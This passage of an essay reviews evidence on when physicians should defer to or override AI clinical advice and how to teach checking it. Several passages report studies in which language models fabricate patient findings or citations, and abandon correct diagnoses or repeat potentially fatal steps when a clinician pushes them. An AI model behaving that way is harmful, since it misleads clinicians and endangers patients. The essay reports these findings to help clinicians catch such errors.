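Missing or wrong inputs are a stronger reason for doubt, because they can make even an excellent tool give bad advice. A good formula will still produce the wrong dose if it uses the wrong weight. Psychologists call a related situation a "broken leg" case, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema but has no record that he has just broken his leg. In medicine the missing fact may be a rash, a smell of alcohol, or a daughter's remark that her father has stopped taking his pills. If the physician knows something important that the tool never received, the tool's disagreement is weak evidence that the physician is wrong.

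An AI's agreement should count for less when it rests on evidence the physician has already used. If a blood test made the physician suspect a disease and the AI has read the same result, its opinion is only partly independent. A physician who treats it as fully independent becomes too confident. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyze this double-counting in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. In their mathematical model, it can make physicians with a moderately good AI less accurate than physicians with none, even though the AI's advice contains real information.

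The possibility of a rare disease doesn't clearly indicate how far to rely on AI, because the physician has seen few examples and the tool may have too. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 76 physicians completed the study of an LLM built for this purpose. Before receiving help, the comparison group diagnosed 11.5% of cases correctly. Physicians with the LLM and the internet later reached 49%, significantly more than those with the internet alone, but their wrong diagnoses more often came with high confidence. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) describes five junior specialists whose accuracy differed widely without AI and converged on 47% to 50% with it, most clearly for rare diseases. Such help is useful even though about half the diagnoses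 are still wrong, but when a rare disease is a serious possibility, a confirming test is usually better than trusting either the physician or the AI.

How much a physician should rely on a tool can also depend on whether it flags a problem or clears the patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites pooled results in which AI tools that look for blood clots in the lungs found 88% of clots and correctly cleared 86% of patients without one. Suppose that 15 of every 100 patients scanned have a clot. Such a tool would flag about 25 patients, of whom about 13 would have a clot, and clear about 75, of whom about two would have one. A flag would therefore be right about half the time, and an all-clear about 98% of the time.

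The researchers followed 389 radiologists who used one such product on 117,063 scans. The radiologists agreed with 97% of its all-clears but only 84% of its flags. They rejected 30% of flags in the first year and 12% in the second, either because they had learned when the tool was right or because they had stopped checking it. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flags while others accepted nearly all. Unless their patients differed greatly, at least one group was relying on the tool too much or too little.

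Repeat scans give limited evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. Some patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice had another scan within 30 days, and in 54% of these scans the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses were probably mistaken, but treatment may have dissolved other clots before the repeat scan, and only 3.8% of all patients came back for one.

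When one possible mistake is far worse than the other, a physician should require more evidence before accepting advice that risks the worse one. This often means requiring more evidence to accept reassurance than to accept a warning. LLM advice needs particular care because it can leave out something the patient needs. In Wu and colleagues' test, following the AI's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Even when a physician has good reason to accept every item in an LLM's plan, there may be little reason to think the plan is complete.

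Other signs favor relying more on the tool, such as a good record in similar patients and complete, correct inputs. Physicians working outside their specialty may also have reason to rely on it more, because their unaided judgment is weaker there. But they are also less able to spot a bad answer, so greater reliance is sensible only if the tool's record is good.

### The argument for deferring to AI

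In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla published an essay in the medical journal JAMA, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They argue that in cognitive work such as taking histories, diagnosing and choosing treatments, AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not the physicians use AI. On this view, physicians who try to correct the AI will mostly make its answers worse, and teaching them when to override it is a mistake.

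Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes the essay's evidence. In one study, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. An analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical, found that pairing people with AI helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physician–AI teams did not outperform AI alone. The essay's explanations are that people distrust algorithms even after learning that they are more accurate, and that physicians who rely on AI may lose skills they would need to correct it. Co-author Neal Khosla runs the AI health company Curai Health, and co-author Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI, so both have a financial interest.

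*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reported the first well-known result of this kind, that GPT-4 alone scored far higher than physicians who could consult it. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. Graders gave them points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. After statistical adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores by 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, but that interval was wide (2 to 30) because the researchers had tested it on only six cases. They had also refined their prompt in advance, whereas more than half of the physicians used LLMs less than once a month or never. The trial took place in late 2023, and both the models and physicians' familiarity with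 them have changed a great deal since.

Pooling the studies that followed has not settled whether clinicians do better with an LLM. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies published up to June 2025 that met their criteria. Two studies of diagnostic accuracy suggested that clinicians with an LLM were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with great harm or great benefit. Two studies that scored diagnosis and management together found a gain of 4.9 points, but the researchers predicted that a new study in a different setting could find anything from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. In studies that also tested the LLM alone, clinicians with an LLM did not always outperform it.

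Wu and colleagues' randomized trial of April 2026 used a much newer model, GPT-5.4, and asked for treatment plans as well as diagnoses. Each of 101 US generalist physicians wrote plans for six of the specialist-advice cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Plans written with access to AI scored higher than those written without it, but lower than those that leading LLMs produced alone. The physicians often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had shown them, and those who used it sent fewer than two messages per case on average. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two other trials, by Goh and colleagues in 2025 and Everett and colleagues in 2026, in which AI also helped physicians but didn't make them clearly better than AI alone.

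Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, show mathematically why this happens so often. Suppose the AI is more accurate overall, and the physician's final answer is always either their own first answer or the AI's. The pair can then be more accurate than the AI alone only if the physician's overrides are right more often than wrong. Campagner and colleagues checked this result against seven clinical datasets, six of them from the experiments in which Cabitza and colleagues had found widespread under-reliance.

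| Task | Physician alone | AI alone | Physician with AI | Overrides that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk in the bowel | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Severity of ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Growths in the bowel | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
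| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

Physicians with AI beat both the AI and their own unaided performance in the last three tasks, where they were at least slightly better than the AI without its help. In the first four, where the AI was better, most of their overrides were wrong, and they would have done better to follow the AI every time.

The physicians did have some ability to tell right advice from wrong, however. In the bleeding task, they kept their own answer in 85% of the disagreements in which they were right and in 63% of those in which the AI was right. This was not enough to match the AI, which was right in about two-thirds of the disagreements. To match it, they would have had to keep their own answer in only about 40% of the disagreements in which the AI was right. Physicians must be more selective about overriding a better AI. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model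 for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), an AI model alone was right in 97.7% of cases. If a pathologist overrode such a model in five cases out of 100, most of those overrides would be wrong, however skilled the pathologist was.

Critics of the JAMA essay mostly dispute what the comparisons measured. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that many of the studies score steps such as ordering the right test, often with simulated patients, and that improving these steps does not always make patients healthier. He cites a randomized trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which an LLM improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*,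 2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. That may justify having a physician present, but it does not show that the physician should overrule the AI's diagnosis.

The evidence therefore supports limited deference to AI. When a tool has proved clearly better than physicians on similar patients, given the same information, the physician should follow it unless there is a specific reason not to. These experiments have not shown whether AI alone gives patients better care.

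### What remains when the tool is better at everything

Suppose that the tool in the worked example improves until it is right in 85% of unusual cases, against the physician's 80%. It is now more accurate than the physician in both common and unusual cases, which removes one reason for conditional reliance. Always following the tool gives the right answer in 93% of cases, and sorting patients into common and unusual cases to decide when to follow it can only lower that figure.

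The tool is still wrong about some patients whom the physician gets right. If their mistakes are independent, there are 58 such patients in every 1,000, compared with 148 for whom the tool is right and the physician wrong. A physician who overrides because the advice feels wrong will on average be right in only 28% of disagreements, so a vague sense that the patient is unusual no longer justifies an override. But a physician who can point to a specific problem with the tool's information, such as a mistyped potassium level or a finding that never reached the record, may well be right to override.

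Unequal harms also matter. If missing a disease is five times as harmful as treating it unnecessarily, a 28% chance that the physician's suspicion is right justifies treatment or at least a test. The physician can accept that the tool is probably right and still act on the possibility that it is wrong. This reason would be weaker if the tool gave reliable probabilities and factored the harms into its advice, because the physician's suspicion would then matter only if it rested on information the tool had not used. Some of the harms depend on the patient, who may prefer a small risk of a missed disease to another month of tests, and the tool can account for that preference only if someone enters it.

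For many clinical questions, physicians can also combine the tool's answer with their own instead of choosing between them. A treatment plan, for example, is a list to which they can add the tool's good ideas. Wu and colleagues calculated that if the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 showed them, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's advice as they had used it. Physicians may therefore have something to add even where AI does better alone. However, the scoring may have favored long plans because it treated actions that a physician left unstated as omissions, and nobody has tested such combined plans on patients.

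Someone must also check that the tool is still as good as its record, because software updates and changes in the patients can make an old comparison misleading. If no one looks for errors, no one will know when deference has stopped being the better policy. A hospital can compare a sample of the advice with what later happened to the patients, without requiring every physician to second-guess every answer.

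Epocrates notes that payment, regulation and liability rules still assume that a human supervises the AI. Those rules give physicians a reason to stay involved, but they aren't evidence that overriding the AI helps patients.

How long physicians can improve on AI depends partly on how well they use it. In Amin and colleagues' model, if AI keeps improving but physicians get no better at combining its advice with their own judgment, AI alone eventually outperforms physicians with AI. Physicians can delay that point by combining the two better, especially by not double-counting evidence that both they and the AI have used.

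## How to question a piece of AI advice

A physician who overrules a good AI tool needs a specific reason, and the routine below is a way of looking for one.

| Step | Errors it can catch | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| **Write down one's own assessment** | Adopting a suggestion without having thought about the case | 1 to 2 minutes |
| **Check each stated fact against the patient's record** | Invented, outdated or mistyped findings | Seconds per fact, longer in a thick record |
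| **List the evidence for and against** | A conclusion that does not follow from the facts | 1 to 2 minutes |
| **Ask what is missing** | An omitted diagnosis, test or risk, or a fact the AI never received | About a minute |
| **Open any cited source** | A source that does not exist, does not support the claim or concerns different patients | A minute to find the passage, much longer to judge the study |
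| **Ask what finding would change the answer** | Overconfidence, and tests that could not affect the decision | Under a minute |
| **Accept, modify, reject, or seek a test or a colleague** | Discarding good advice because of one mistake, or acting on a doubt that someone could resolve | Seconds, unless a test or referral follows |

Only the first of these times is based on a measurement, and the others are rough estimates. The steps come from separate lines of research and teaching, and apparently nobody has tested them together.

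The full routine could take five to ten minutes, which is too long for every alert, so it suits advice that would change an important decision. For an ordinary risk score, it may be enough to check the inputs and ask what the score left out. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025) uses the term "adaptive practice" for the ability to move between efficient habit and slower, more flexible problem solving. That ability includes knowing when advice deserves the slower treatment.

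### A seeded error, step by step

In a trial in Lahore, Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues deliberately placed errors in some of the AI advice that physicians could consult. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a case from the trial's supplement. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that grew worse as the day went on. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. To support this, it cited an electromyogram, a recording of the muscles' electrical activity, which the physicians had never received.

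A physician who writes down "myasthenia gravis" before reading the AI's argument for ALS will notice the conflict immediately. Without a written diagnosis, the physician may take the patient's trouble swallowing as confirmation of ALS, although both diseases can cause it.

The next step is to check the record for each fact the AI stated. The record includes the trouble swallowing but not the electromyogram. Checking a short vignette takes less than a minute. In a real hospital record, the electromyogram result might be in a scanned letter from another clinic, so the physician should look for the original report and ask the patient whether she remembers having the test.

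The AI's conclusion can still be right even if it invented a fact, so the physician sets the electromyogram aside and compares the remaining findings with both diagnoses.

| Finding | Myasthenia gravis | ALS |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble swallowing | Fits | Fits |
| Drooping eyelids | Typical | Unusual |
| Weakness that worsens during the day | Typical | Less typical |
| Antibodies | Strong support | Not explained |

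Nothing on this list favors ALS over myasthenia gravis. The physician then asks what the advice leaves out. Any argument for ALS has to account for the antibodies. Someone should check her breathing whichever disease she has, because both can weaken the breathing muscles. The AI also may not know which medicines she takes, and some drugs make myasthenia gravis worse.

Opening a cited source would probably not have exposed this error, because even an accurate article about ALS could not show whether this woman had ever had an electromyogram.

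A real electromyogram showing widespread loss of the nerve supply to her muscles would make ALS a serious possibility. If her muscles' response faded during repeated electrical stimulation of the nerve, myasthenia gravis would become even more likely. The physician can therefore reject ALS as the leading diagnosis, order the missing tests and call a neurologist. A mistake would be serious because myasthenia gravis usually responds to treatment, and a patient wrongly told that she has ALS might not get it.

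### Whose opinion should come first

People may find it hard to think independently of an answer they have already seen. In Columbia University's account of its study of skin diagnosis, physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgment, especially if the suggestion came with an LLM's explanation. In a review that Bihorac cites, W. Michael Brode advises physicians to make their own assessment before consulting AI.

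However, a randomized trial that compared the two orders found no clear advantage in having the physician go first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) studied 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour for up to six written cases and used a version of GPT-4 customized for diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group worked alone first, using ordinary references, and then saw the AI's analysis. The system could also produce a table of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

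Physicians scored 75% on their own, 82% when they worked alone before seeing the AI's advice, and 85% when they saw the advice first. AI alone averaged 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect only differences of about 10 points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the advice first scored 8.9% better (95% confidence interval 1.1% to 16%). They averaged 631 seconds per case. Those who worked alone first averaged 688, or 723 after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, so working alone first took about a minute to a minute and a half longer.

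The scores are weaker evidence against independent assessment than they seem. The AI was usually better than the physicians, so deferring to it would usually have raised their scores. The researchers did not plant errors in the AI's advice, so the trial provides little evidence about which order better protects patients from bad advice. Even so, among physicians who worked alone first, the score for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they consulted the AI and rose in 52.

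Other evidence is also mixed. Bihorac cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgment first did not improve their overall accuracy. In Pesapane's experiment, the order also made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed manipulated advice.

Writing down an assessment is still useful because it lets the physician and a supervisor see whether the advice changed the physician's mind. But the assessment should not become a position to defend, as wrong first answers often did in Cabitza and colleagues' experiments.

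The physician should also withhold their own assessment from the AI at first, because the AI may repeat it and the physician could easily mistake the repetition for a second opinion. Everett and colleagues compared physicians' and the AI's lists of diagnoses in a random sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's list, against 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyze the case independently.

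*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect using 61 published hospital cases and 21 versions or settings of eight models. The researchers gave each model a case alone, then with a simulated clinician's diagnoses and plans. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than with the case alone. When the list omitted it, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

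Some of the misleading plans contained steps that independent clinicians considered potentially fatal. Across 20 runs per case, GPT-4o repeated 78% of these steps at least once, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 26%. These models are older than the best available in late 2026, but the range shows that physicians cannot assume a system will correct them.

If a physician wants comments on their own reasoning, they can ask for them after the AI has answered independently. Saying they are unsure also helps. In three models, adding a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" largely restored the accuracy lost to misleading input, while preserving the benefit of good input. However, it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps.

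Arguing with the AI is a poor way to check its advice, because whether it changes its answer is not good evidence of who is right. When GPT-4o had the right diagnosis and a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong one, the model switched 97% of the time. GPT-5's reasoning versions switched only about 6% to 7% of the time, but when they were wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, they switched in only about 27% of cases.

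### Checking facts and opening sources

AI systems invent facts often enough to justify checking each fact that matters. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* tested AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task themselves, in simulated consultations. In one set of cases, the original system fabricated patient statements or measurement results in 97% of consultations, averaging 3.4 per consultation. A filter blocked most of these fabrications, but the rest still affected the diagnosis in about 70% of consultations. An improved version reduced that share to 36%. These agents had to gather information during the consultation, so these rates do not apply to an LLM that receives a complete case.

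Distortions can be less obvious than an invented test. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI said a patient had a fever when the case gave a temperature of 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F. The patient had felt feverish, which probably explains the mistake. One participant noticed, and the AI corrected itself. After such a correction, it is sensible to enter the right fact in a new conversation and see whether the advice changes, because one wrong detail may matter a great deal or not at all.

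Checking AI advice against the patient's record works only if the record is independent of the AI. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) examined what happens when AI-written notes enter a patient's file and another LLM later summarizes it. Tentative diagnoses without support in the original record passed into the new summaries, and standard quality measures did not detect them. The researchers added artificial notes to older records, so they did not measure how often this happens in hospitals. Still, a physician who finds "possible ALS" in last month's summary may be reading only an earlier AI suggestion. Laboratory results, signed test reports and the patient are better sources.

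Citations deserve a similar check. In Chanda and colleagues' study of dermatology physicians, participants judged that only about 61% of the sources supported the LLM's answer. When most raters thought at least one source supported the answer, it was correct 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they found no support. Opening the sources therefore helps physicians tell right advice from wrong. But most unsupported answers were still correct, so missing support is a reason to look further, not to reject the answer automatically.

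The physicians seem to have given citations too much weight in both directions. When they were wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if a source seemed to support it and only 34% of the time if none did. They also usually abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one. A supportive passage may come from a study of patients very different from the physician's own, so the physician should check who took part and what the researchers compared before using it to settle a disagreement.

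### When explanations help and when they mislead

An explanation can speed up checking because it lays out evidence that the physician would otherwise have to gather. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested different kinds of explanation on 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without an LLM. The others saw a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

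| Form of advice | Gain over no LLM, percentage points | Accuracy of the LLM's first diagnosis | How often radiologists followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 75% | 25% to 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 65% | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 80% | 30% |

The ranges in the last column reflect whether the accompanying explanation was correct. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify errors. They may be right, but radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw hardly any explanation. Those shown the reasoning also followed right diagnoses 91% of the time when it was sound and 94% when it contained errors, so they do not seem to have been checking it very closely.

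Some of the gain came from the LLM itself, which was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. After the researchers adjusted for this, radiologists who saw the reasoning still did best. But when the researchers compared only the cases where all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong, seeing the reasoning gave no significant advantage. That comparison leaves out many of the cases where the form of advice could have mattered, so it does not settle the question either.

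Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named diagnoses can seem to cover every possibility. They cite psychological research in which people overlooked causes that were missing from a diagram. Before choosing from an AI's list, a physician can add a line for "something else" and try to fill it.

The effect of an explanation depends on the reader's knowledge as well as the explanation's form. In Columbia's study of nearly 800 people, fluent explanations of wrong advice lowered laypeople's accuracy but not physicians'. When the AI was right, explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13%. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. The lead researcher, Orson Xu, proposes that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced readers treat it as part of the evidence.

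This fits Teng and colleagues' trial, in which misleading explanations harmed novice students. But clinical training is not always enough. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that in Jabbour and colleagues' study, explanations raised clinicians' accuracy with biased predictions only from 61.7% to 63.9%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Explanations are most useful when they contain claims the physician can check elsewhere, such as "the antibody test was positive" or "the mass is in the upper left lobe." "The overall picture is most consistent with ALS" sounds like a reason but contains nothing the physician can look up.

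### When the physician does not know enough to check

In *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?*, Ashoo (2026) argues that physicians often cannot verify advice in any meaningful sense. He distinguishes three tasks. Checking whether a source exists and contains the cited claim is fairly easy. Judging whether the AI has interpreted the study correctly, including its limits and whom it excluded, takes much longer. The hardest task is deciding whether a conclusion drawn from several studies is right for this patient, since the recommendation can be wrong even when every citation is accurate. A physician who does all this properly has nearly repeated the work that the AI was supposed to save.

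Ashoo also cites a September 2026 study in which junior clinicians detected only 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher. The participants were inexperienced and the encounters were simulated, but the result makes it hard to defend a safety policy that relies only on clinicians to review the output.

The objection is strongest when a physician must already know the answer to recognize a mistake. A family physician may be unable to tell which of two cancer drugs is better, however carefully they read the AI's reasons. But many answers are easier to check than to find. A physician who would never have thought of a rare hormonal disease can order the blood test for it once the AI suggests it. For such questions, the AI can save a lot of work even if the physician checks every suggestion.

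Physicians can check other parts of the advice without specialist knowledge. They can confirm the patient's weight, kidney function, allergies and current medicines, and compare the proposed dose with a drug reference. These checks can catch some of the mistakes most likely to cause immediate harm, but they cannot show that the drug is the best choice.

Asking the same question again in a new conversation can expose unstable advice. Everett and colleagues found that their system sometimes gave different recommendations for the same case. Lopez and colleagues kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. Averaged across models, the AI had adopted 32% of the simulated clinician's potentially fatal steps. Filtering reduced this to 5% and kept 73% of the helpful steps. A physician will not run a case 20 times, but software could. Repetition cannot reveal an error that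 the system makes every time.

To answer any questions that remain, the physician needs a colleague, a test or the tool's record in similar patients. Asking a specialist a narrow question, such as whether the patient's kidney function rules out the drug, takes less time than asking for a full review. If no one is available and the decision cannot wait, it makes sense to prefer an easily reversed action and arrange an early follow-up. The physician may still follow the advice if the tool has a good record, but should recognize that they are relying on that record and that nobody has verified the answer.

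### How supervisors can teach the questions

Two teaching models give supervisors a way to discuss AI advice with students and residents. Abdulnour and colleagues proposed DEFT-AI (diagnosis, evidence, feedback and teaching) partly because trainees who hand their clinical reasoning to an AI may lose skills, never develop them, or learn wrong habits from the AI's mistakes. According to *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI*, from the University of California, San Francisco, the model covers supervision of both the learner's thinking and their use of AI.

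Applied to the Lahore case, a conversation along these lines could go as follows:

- **Diagnosis:** The supervisor asks the resident what they think the patient has, what they thought before consulting the AI and what they asked it.
- **Evidence:** The resident explains which findings support myasthenia gravis or ALS and shows where each one appears in the record. The missing electromyogram should come to light here.
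- **Feedback:** The supervisor comments on the clinical reasoning and on the way the resident checked the advice. A resident who reached the right diagnosis but believed in the electromyogram still has something to learn.
- **Teaching:** The supervisor picks out a lesson for the next patient, perhaps why weakness that varies during the day matters, or how to trace a test result to its original report.

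In *When Clinical AI and Learner Reasoning Conflict*, Heslin (2026) introduces SEED (surface, explore, evaluate, decide) for moments when the learner and the AI disagree. In one of Heslin's invented cases, a student wants to send home a 52-year-old woman with chest pain. The pain is sharp, changes with position and returns when the student presses on her chest. Her heart tracing is normal and she has no worrying risk factors. But an AI tool rates her risk as intermediate and recommends admission.

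- **Surface:** The student explains their reasoning and states exactly where the AI's recommendation differs. This makes the disagreement something to discuss before anyone decides who is right.
- **Explore:** The supervisor asks which findings the student weighed most heavily, which inputs the tool uses and what it may be assuming. The tool may have given great weight to the words "chest pain" and none to the examination.
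- **Evaluate:** They consider what context the tool lacks, how confident the student is, what would change the student's mind and what would happen if either recommendation proved wrong. Sending home a patient with a heart attack would be much worse than an unnecessary night in hospital.
- **Decide:** The student settles on a plan, records the reasons for any departure from the AI's advice and explains the decision to the patient. They also arrange follow-up and tell her when to return.

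Another of Heslin's cases shows that a disagreement with an AI may be about acceptable risk rather than facts. A resident wants to treat a man's pneumonia at home, while the AI estimates a 23% chance that this will fail and recommends admission. The resident may accept that estimate and still expect home treatment to work, since it implies a 77% chance of success. The discussion would then need to cover how much risk is acceptable and how quickly the man could get back to the hospital.

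Heslin also suggests asking the AI why its recommendation differs from the learner's. The reply can reveal a missing input, but it needs the same checks as the original advice. Lopez and colleagues found that some models readily abandon a correct diagnosis when a clinician challenges it.

The evidence for both models is thin. DEFT-AI comes from a review article that proposes the method but does not test it. Heslin used only hypothetical cases and left it to future research to test whether SEED is practical and improves learning. SEED also begins with a disagreement, so it misses cases in which the learner and the AI make the same mistake. In the Spanish consultations, physicians often made the same mistake as an AI whose advice they had not seen. Supervisors could catch such cases by sometimes asking the same questions when the learner and the AI agree.

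## Teaching with correct, incorrect, incomplete and overconfident examples

A supervisor can teach from a disagreement on the ward, but cannot choose when one happens and may not learn the right answer for days. With a prepared case, the teacher chooses the timing, knows the answer, decides what (if anything) is wrong with the AI advice, and can give the same case to many learners.

Several educators have proposed teaching with faulty AI output. An article on AI in medical education, summarized by BMJ Group, recommends mixing correct and deliberately flawed AI answers and having learners accept, amend or reject each one, using primary sources to justify their decisions. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) recommends simulations with intentionally wrong advice, plus a "diagnostic time-out"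 whenever the advice conflicts with the patient's condition. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Education* (Hayes, 2026) proposes that radiography students practise on images and AI settings with planted faults. An article in CHEST Physician mentions that trainees need judgment to recognize incomplete, miscalibrated or incorrect AI output.

None of these proposals combines correct, incorrect, incomplete and overconfident advice in one set of cases, and apparently nobody has tested such a set. The argument for using one is based on experiments with some of its parts, and most of those experiments were outside medicine.

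### One patient, four pieces of advice

A 61-year-old man with long-standing high blood pressure comes to the emergency department with sudden, severe chest pain that radiates to his back. His systolic blood pressure (the upper number) is 168 in the right arm and 124 in the left. His heart tracing is inconclusive. His level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, is slightly high. He has not yet had a chest scan.

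The pain and the unequal pressures suggest aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's main artery that lets blood force the wall's layers apart. A CT scan with contrast dye can usually confirm or rule it out. The troponin also fits a heart attack, whose usual treatment includes anticoagulants, drugs that hinder clotting. In a patient with a dissection, these drugs can make bleeding much worse and may contribute to death.

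| Version | AI advice | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Aortic dissection is the leading concern. Get an urgent CT scan of the aorta and withhold anticoagulants until the result is back. | Confirm the arm pressures and act without delay |
| **Incorrect** | The pain and troponin point to a heart attack. Start an anticoagulant now. | Withhold the anticoagulant and order the scan |
| **Incomplete** | Consider a heart attack, a clot in the lungs, inflammation around the heart and acid reflux. Repeat the troponin test. | Add dissection to the list and order the scan |
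| **Overconfident** | This is an aortic dissection. There is no need to consider anything else. | Treat dissection as probable, order the scan and keep the alternatives open |

The correct version trains learners to recognize good advice and use it promptly. Dissection can kill within hours, so a learner who delays the scan to show independence from the AI makes a serious mistake. In the debriefing, the teacher can ask which facts the learner checked and why those were enough. If the learner rejected the advice, the teacher can ask which finding seemed to contradict it.

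The incorrect version lets learners practise avoiding commission errors. In the debriefing, the teacher can ask which finding a heart attack doesn't explain. The troponin should make the mistake tempting, because learners get little practice from obvious errors. In Festor and colleagues' intensive-care simulation, for example, physicians caught most of the extreme doses. A teacher can make the case harder by attaching a genuine article about heart attacks, so that learners have to decide whether a real source applies to the patient. In Chanda and colleagues' study, sources that seemed to support wrong advice often misled physicians.

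Teachers can also vary the type of mistake. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of false AI output, distinguishes factual errors, conflicts with the context, conflicts with the input and false citations. In this case, the advice might state that the pressures are equal in both arms, or cite a guideline that does not exist. The review also describes a study that traced more than 64% of such errors to faulty reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Some incorrect examples should therefore draw a wrong conclusion from accurate facts.

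The incomplete version is about omission errors. Every diagnosis on the list is reasonable, so a learner can check each line and find nothing wrong. The debriefing can start with what the learner wrote down before seeing the advice, then move to which dangerous diagnosis is missing. LLMs seem prone to omissions. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) describes tests on 29 vignettes in which several models did well on the final diagnosis but persistently struggled to produce and maintain a broad list of possibilities. Omissions also made up most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' test.

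Sometimes the physician causes the omission. If a learner types "chest pain, troponin slightly high" and leaves out the blood pressure in each arm, little in the request points to dissection. CHEST Physician reports that the physician Richard Schwartzstein criticized AI-enabled simulations because they often supply a complete history and full laboratory results, which doctors in ordinary practice don't have. In a more realistic exercise, learners would question an actor playing the patient, decide whether to measure blood pressure in both arms, and write the request to the AI themselves.

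The overconfident version trains learners to separate how certain the advice sounds from how much evidence supports it. Before the scan result arrives, the teacher asks each learner to estimate the chance of dissection and to name a result that would lower that estimate.

A learner who has seen one version of a case knows the answer to the other three. One solution is to divide a class into four groups, give each a different version and have them compare plans afterwards. Since the patient is the same, a large difference between the plans probably came from the advice. Alternatively, the teacher can write cases about four different patients with the same kind of problem. The advice should be similar in length, layout and tone in all four versions, except for the certainty in the overconfident one, or learners will spot the flawed advice by its style.

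### Why some overconfident advice should be right

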